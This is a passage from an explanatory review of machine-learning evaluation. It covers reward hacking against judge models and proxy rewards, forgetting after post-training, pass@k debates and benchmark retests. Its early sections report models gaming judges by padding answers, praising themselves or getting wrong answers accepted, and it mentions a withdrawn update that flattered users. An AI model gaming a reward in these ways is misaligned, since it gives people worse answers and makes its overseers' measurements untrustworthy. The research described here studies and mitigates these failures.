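The same design works for rubric rewards, in which a judge model marks each answer against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much to run, so using it to grade every training answer would be expensive.

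The gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions the gold score fell much more steeply, dropping about 22 points from a peak of 67.5 per cent.

If the cheap judge were just consistently too generous, one curve wouldn't fall while the other rose. It is harder to rule out that the gold judge's errors changed as the model's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet criteria such as "well-organized" whatever the question. On science questions, every late answer ran up to the length limit.

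They make the target less predictable by randomly dropping 30 or 50 per cent of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, though at least three always remain. They score all 16 answers to a question against the same reduced list so that the rewards are comparable. They use the full rubric for testing.

An example shows why this might help. Two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points on the full rubric. The first earns all 4 points from a single criterion, and the second earns 1 point from each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50 per cent chance of dropping out, both answers have an average advantage of 2 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore receives a noisier reward than a broad improvement does, so the model may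 learn the trick more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

The results were modest, as these gold scores show. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B model | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B model | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
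| Medical, 1.7B model | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B model | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B model | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B model | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropout recovered roughly half of the late decline on medical questions. On science questions, the gold score still fell 16 to 18 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues trained for two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than postpone the collapse by a few hundred steps. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, possibly because the model is learning to exploit those criteria.

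Some rubrics include the same requirement twice, so a trick can still earn reward when only one copy is dropped. With 50 per cent dropout, both copies are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the gold scores further.

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, however, so it mainly helps developers who don't know when to stop training. A developer who could see the gold score would do about as well by keeping the model from step 240.

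### A better judge

Making the judge more accurate may help more than randomising its criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two judges in otherwise identical runs, using a panel of three leading models from different companies as the gold scorer. GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the stronger GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92 per cent of both.

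At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a broader test than HealthBench-Hard, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

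Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare the trained model with its untrained starting point. The panel preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of medical prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained about 1 point for completeness but lost nearly 3 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

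So the same run improves steadily by one gold score and declines by another. Both scores come from AI models, and only comparisons by human readers could settle which is closer to the truth. Still, a gold scorer that uses the same rubric as the training judge cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their design, which measures the difference between the proxy and the gold model but not that between the gold model and what people want.

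### Known answers and planted flaws

One way around this problem is to use tasks with known answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. Their only reward was a judge's opinion of whether a solution was correct, formed without seeing the right answer. The gold score was the share of correct answers on 200 problems held out of training.

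Here accuracy hardly rose at first. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the largest average gain at any point was 3.7 percentage points, about what chance could produce, but the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst case, a judge with 1 billion parameters came to accept almost everything the 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy did not change. Even that judge accepted a fluent solution that correctly worked out three numbers, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

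Wang also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, which tests whether the method works on models this small. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with true answers, which makes its flat results under the judges less informative but doesn't weaken the evidence from its collapses.

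In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to the reward. They took an ordinary judge's score as the clean reward and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format, a blessing or praise of itself. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total. Because they knew what the flaw was, they could tell when the model began to exploit it.

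In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the model learned to use the trick, and the clean reward then levelled off or fell. The model started using the trick somewhere between step 68 and step 478. It learned tricks earlier if they already tended to occur in good answers, presumably because training reinforced them along with real improvements. On an instruction-following dataset, for instance, it started using the favoured words around step 116 but didn't start praising itself until about step 478.

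The damage carried over to ordinary tests. Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the other two combinations, the model never learned to exploit the planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect the features were so rare in those settings that the model might have needed a much longer run to discover them.

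### When quality rises, falls or does neither

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In best-of-*n*, the pattern depends on how true quality varies with the proxy's ranking of the answers.

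Suppose that a judge ranks 99 per cent of answers correctly, with quality increasing evenly from 0 to 0.99, but puts the remaining 1 per cent, which are worthless, at the very top. A random answer has an average quality of 0.49. The judge's favourite out of 10 averages 0.81, since only about one batch in ten contains a worthless answer. With 100 answers, the chance of at least one worthless answer is 63 per cent, and the favourite's average quality falls to 0.36. With 1,000, its average quality is practically zero. A judge that is wrong about one answer in a hundred can therefore improve on random choice when it picks from a few answers, but do worse than random when it picks from many.

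If the judge had ranked every answer correctly, quality would have kept rising, and if it had ranked them in reverse, any selection would have lowered quality. Quality can fall and then rise if the judge overrates mediocre answers but ranks the very best correctly. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that best-of-*n* allows at most one turning point. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but not in general. With a judge that is right about ordinary answers, overrates a band near the top and is right again about the top 0.1%, quality would rise, fall and rise again.

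Several runs showed no decline, including those with the strong judge on HealthBench and the two biases that the model never exploited. The largest model tested by Rafailov and colleagues also showed little or no decline under one of the three training methods, which aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers. A flat or rising curve can also mean that the run ended too soon. In the self-praise experiment, for example, the problem was not yet visible at step 400.

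Most of these models are much smaller than those in current products, so the step numbers don't carry over. The pattern seems to persist as models grow, at least within the range tested. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured similar exploitation of the weak judge in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It is unknown whether this holds for far larger models, which may find ways to exploit a reward that small ones can't.

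### Choosing and renewing a reward

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the judge that scores highest on a test of judging can lead to a worse writer. They trained judges of short stories in two versions, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold scorer, a 32-billion-parameter model, on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak quality.

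One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, this gap means the peak version would outscore the later one under the gold scorer about 85 times in 100. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when it was already bigger than the writer. But less accurate versions of a reasoning judge, saved partway through its training, sometimes provided better rewards than the finished judge.

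These results call for caution because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and the gold scorer was the kind that answers immediately, so it may share some biases with the judges that did well. A small follow-up with a different gold scorer was inconclusive. Even so, a test of judges is also a benchmark, and a judge's agreement on a fixed set of human-written stories doesn't necessarily predict how reliable it will be when a model is trained against it.

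Developers can also replace the reward as it becomes less reliable. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to calculate the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons at regular intervals. Covering a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a single proxy raises the gold score by at most 1.36, and that gain has vanished by *d* = 7.4. Four rounds over the same distance would raise it by about 5.1. If that is right, gains can accumulate across a series of rewards even though each one fails when optimised too far. The calculation assumes that every new proxy restarts the curve with the same α and β. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

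A new reward also has to correct the old one's mistakes, and fresh labels don't guarantee that. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in a thousand. If experts label 100 typical answers, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they will see even one overrated answer, so the revised judge will probably have the same flaw. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) draw the answers for labelling from a model already optimised against the old judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. They tested this on drafting clinical notes and on a task that tempts a model to flatter users. Revising the judge with labels on typical answers left the reward hacking in place, while using labels on the answers they selected reduced it. Their mathematical guarantee requires the old judge to be fairly close to the truth already, which they note a developer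 usually can't check.

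## Controlled experiments: whether new training erases old abilities

Training can also improve the skill it targets while damaging others. If training for each new favoured measure weakened the skills built for the last one, earlier gains within a single model would fall back towards their starting level. The most direct check is to test a model's older skills with the same tests before and after new training.

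### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce the error on that task, but nothing in the new data shows how the changes affect older tasks. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how new training can erase an old ability. The old task requires *a* = 1 and the new one requires *a* + *b* = 3. The model starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it is perfect at the old task. Training on the new task raises both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the sum, and stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The model has learned the new task and lost the old one, although *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 would have worked for both. Mixing in examples of the old task would have led the model to that solution.

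In large language models the losses are usually partial. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then train it further on instructions, preferences and rewards, which is called post-training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks, question by question. After Alibaba trained its base model Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions, 6.7 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 8.2 per cent from wrong to right, after a correction for lucky guesses. In mathematics the model lost 4.5 per cent and gained 15.9 per cent. On a small group of questions about sports and films, it lost 15.2 per cent and gained 3.0 per cent.

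The correction for luck is probably too small. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so that it scores 70 per cent. If it guesses again on the same questions, 7.5 per cent of all its answers will go from right to wrong by chance. The formula that Harmon and colleagues use would subtract only 3 per cent, because it treats the two sets of guesses as if they fell on unrelated questions. Some of the measured forgetting, and a similar amount of the measured gain, is therefore likely to be noise.

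Specialised training can cause larger losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material mixed with general data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, lowered the models' general scores by an average of 12.7 per cent of their original level. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered them by about 2.5 per cent. The usual benchmarks can miss such losses. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on popular tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but 16.4 per cent lower on multilingual tests.

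A model's score can fall even if it still has the ability being tested. Thede and colleagues count some changes in behaviour as forgetting, such as shorter answers or more refusals. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers to ordinary questions inside Python programs, where the grader couldn't easily find them. A survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the underlying knowledge but stops applying it to the task, and can recover. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning cut the Llama models' instruction-following by 13.5 per cent, and a later round of preference training reduced the loss to 1.7 per cent. It's hard to tell how much of that improvement came from recovering the old ability and how much from learning it again.

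### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

A training method that teaches less may also erase less, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal gains on the new task. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

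Their explanation is that many different changes to a model can solve the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting point. Suppose a model has to name any even number, and it currently says "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and "7" with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. If it removes "7" and keeps the balance between the other two, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always say "2" pushes the probability of "2" to 1, at a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both models are always right, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that 0.22 is the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right in this example.

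They checked this with a small image network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes. They retrained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, then measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how far the weights had moved. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation.

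Later work supports the practical finding better than the explanation. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost almost none of its ability to follow instructions after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its old ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning produced a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far from their starting point by another measure. The one trained on example answers kept 83 per cent of its old performance, while the one trained on its own answers with a teacher's guidance kept 95 per cent. Training a model on its own outputs seems to protect its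 old abilities in some way that the size of the drift doesn't explain.

Reinforcement learning can still do damage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and then tested them on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Gemma, before | Gemma, reinforcement | Gemma, supervised |
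|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science questions | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |

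Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better. The supervised models lost far more, but supervised training also improved Qwen's mathematics far more, so the losses can't be compared at equal gains. The supervised Gemma model is more informative because it gained little in mathematics and got worse on every other test. Its example answers came from a larger Qwen model, whose way of reasoning was presumably less similar to Gemma's. The scores of exactly zero seem more likely to come from answers that the grader couldn't read or that ran past the length limit than from a complete loss of scientific knowledge.

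### The alignment tax

Forgetting became a practical worry for chatbot developers in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using human preferences. People liked the resulting InstructGPT models better than GPT-3, but they did worse on some public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing updates from the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

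*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why such mixing should work, using a toy model that produces an old kind of output with probability β and a new kind with probability 1 − β. If the two kinds hardly overlap and every training example is new, supervised fine-tuning minimises −log(1 − β), which is lowest at β = 0. The old behaviour disappears even though nothing in the training data counts against it. If a share *r* of the examples is old, the quantity to minimise becomes

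−(1 − *r*) log(1 − β) − *r* log β,

which is lowest at β = *r*. Replaying 10 per cent old data would therefore preserve the old behaviour 10 per cent of the time. Real models can usually tell from the prompt which behaviour is wanted, so they may need much less replay than this suggests.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which averaging a model's weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off among the methods tried. When Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of three other models with those of their predecessors, one improved slightly, one got worse and one often fell into repeating words. Thede and colleagues found that averaging weights and limiting how much of the model could change both reduced forgetting but lost some of the new legal skill. Replacing their legal data with general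 instruction data didn't reliably help. General data differs from replay because it may not resemble what the model originally learned from.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or concentrate it?

Even if old scores hold up, reinforcement learning may only make a model better at producing answers it could already find. Researchers study this using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its probability of solving that problem within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass@*k* is the average of this over all the problems.

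Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more kinds of problem. But a low pass@*k* doesn't prove that an ability has vanished. If the trained model still solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its overall pass@100 would be only 55 per cent.

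Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as known answers or unit tests. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

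One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and an AI judge found the reasoning correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues saw. They read the base model's solutions to 25 hard grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The crossover also appears in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

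Another reply is that the choice of training problems is at fault. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once, its chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, and it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

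Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Some of this change must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. A second experiment provides better evidence. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Those attempts contained no correct answers to reinforce, so the training worked by making wrong answers less likely.

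Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model. These are their results for Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, in per cent:

| | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 88.1 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 44.4 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 31.2 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
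| CodeContests | 19.7 | 31.6 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 67.0 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall on AIME 2024 is one problem and the rise on AIME 2025 is four. The large gain is on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved. Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

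The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes long solutions achievable by improving the single steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in eight. The base model could already do every step, but it would have needed an impractical number of attempts to produce the whole solution. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but the difference for a user is large.

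By late 2026, the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve looked too strong, at least for tasks that the base model almost always fails, where longer training seems to help. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that prolonged training on hard problems widened the range of problems a model could solve but could also make it forget easier ones. The paper still describes the question as under debate. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest developers train much bigger models for much longer.

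### Regressions between released versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others, and GPT-4 became less likely to follow users' instructions. Ordinary randomness explains only a little of this, because when they asked the same version the same questions again, its answers disagreed only 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other.

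The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The two can be hard to distinguish from outside the model. If an update makes a model put explanatory text around its programs, a test that tries to run the whole answer as code will fail the model, even if the programs are as good as before. The update is still a regression for anyone whose software depends on the old format, but a different prompt may fix the problem.

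*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can release a new version under an old name, so customers may not know that the model has changed.

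None of these cases shows that a developer has permanently lost an ability. When new training damages a model, the developer normally still has the earlier weights and can go back to them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It can also start again from the base model with a different mix of data. For example, a base model might score 60 on translation and drop to 50 after being trained as a coding assistant. If the next assistant starts from a base model that scores 70 and loses the same 10 points, it will score 60, which is better than the first assistant even though both are worse at translation than their own base models.

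But developers can only repair damage they notice, and they are most likely to notice it on the benchmarks they watch. Skills that no current benchmark covers are therefore more at risk. The legal model that kept its scores on popular tests while getting worse in other languages is an example of damage they could miss.

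## Retesting on fresh questions: how much of a score survives

Researchers test how much of a score depends on a benchmark's particular questions by building a new benchmark as similar as possible to the old one and running the same models on both. They compare how far each score drops and whether the models keep the same order. If every model drops by 10 points, the old scores were too high but still showed which models were better. If only some models drop, the old ranking was partly wrong.

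### Where a drop can come from

Imagine that each test is a random sample from an unlimited pool of possible questions. The drop then splits into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on old pool) + (accuracy on old pool − accuracy on new pool) + (accuracy on new pool − new score).

The first part is mostly the gain specific to the old questions, which can come from overfitting or from contamination (test questions in the training data). The second part is positive if the new pool of questions is harder. The third part is luck in drawing the new questions, and is unlikely to exceed 1 point if there are 10,000 of them.

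Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use this distinction to interpret their retests of image-recognition models. A drop in one model's score could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new test is harder, and comparing many models can help separate the two. Overfitting should be worst in the newest models, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from, while a harder test should affect old and new models alike. Researchers can also compare the tests' difficulty by giving both to people, or to models too old to have seen either. Randomly splitting one test before anyone uses it is better still, because both halves then come from the same pool.

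### A decade of tuning on the same images

The main image recognition benchmarks of the 2010s were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs. Researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost ten years, so many people expected heavy overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported a first retest, in which scores fell by 4 to 10 points on new CIFAR-10 images.

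The 2019 study extended the test to ImageNet, using new images from the same sources as the originals and following the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With five guesses allowed per image, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models didn't lose more accuracy. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. If recent gains had come from overfitting, they should have shrunk on the new images.

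A harder test can produce this pattern by itself. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which images vary in difficulty, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier of skill *s* recognises an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

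Φ(*z*), with *z* = (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

Raising μ lowers *z* by the same amount for every classifier, but stronger classifiers lose fewer percentage points of accuracy because they are already close to 100 per cent. A fall in *z* from 2 to 1.5 cuts accuracy from 97.7 to 93.3 per cent, while a fall from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 84.1 to 69.1 per cent.

Converting some of the published accuracies to *z* gives these results:

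| | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank | Fall in *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 0.34 |
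| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5, but their *z* fell by the same amount. So the better models' smaller drops don't show that they generalised better to new images. On ImageNet, *z* fell slightly more for the best models, which could reflect slight overfitting or slightly more variation in difficulty among the new images.

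There is also direct evidence that the choice of images affects accuracy. Paid online workers had selected the ImageNet images by picking out those that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same candidate photographs, all correctly labelled. On the set where an average of 73 per cent of workers had picked each image, the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower at 85 per cent and 2.1 points higher at 93 per cent. A change in this selection step could therefore produce the entire drop, but it can't fully explain it, because workers picked the original test images only 71 per cent of the time and the models still scored higher on those than on the first new set.

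Recht and colleagues conclude that their new tests were probably harder, though they couldn't identify how. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's original score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Why the tests lasted so well

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of visible overfitting. Researchers may have built only on clear improvements, as the Ladder does. Or the models may have been so similar that choosing the top scorer gained little from luck, since networks of the leading type made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

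Comparisons between models are less noisy when the models make similar mistakes. If two models are each right on 95 per cent of a pool of images and their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores on a random test of 10,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.31 points. If two equally accurate models disagree on only 2 per cent of images, the standard deviation is 0.14 points. A researcher who picks the higher scorer then benefits less from luck, and the ranking is more likely to hold on a new test. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

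Machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle avoid the problem of a harder new test by splitting each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see their public scores during the contest, but the private scores decide the winner. Since both parts come from the same pool, private scores that are systematically lower than public ones are a sign of overfitting.

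*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 contests. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, private scores rose almost exactly in step with public ones. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that the split between its public and private test data wasn't truly random. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular of these contests, public scores differed from private ones by about 1 point in two contests, and in one of those the public scores were lower.

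Faint signs of overfitting remained. The two scores differed by more than a random split should produce, most often among the top submissions and least often among teams' first attempts. This may be partly because many submissions were near-copies that shared the same luck. One contest also had almost 250,000 public examples, enough to detect even a negligible gap.

This reassurance only partly applies to today's AI benchmarks. Two of the contests where public scores were a poor guide had little independent data. One drew its test set from seven people, and the other had 90 public examples. Many current benchmarks are about that size. If a model can do 60 per cent of the kind of task in Terminal-Bench-Science, its score on the benchmark's 70 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. Many AI benchmarks also publish their answers, which Kaggle kept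 secret.

### Language models that may have seen the questions

The ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, and the test images influenced them only through researchers' choices. Language models train on text from across the web, which may include the test itself, so their scores can be inflated even if the developer never looks at the benchmark.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) retested GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write new problems without AI help, matching the number of steps in the original solutions. Independent solvers and auditors cut 2,108 drafts to 1,375, and Zhang and colleagues then discarded more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The resulting test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

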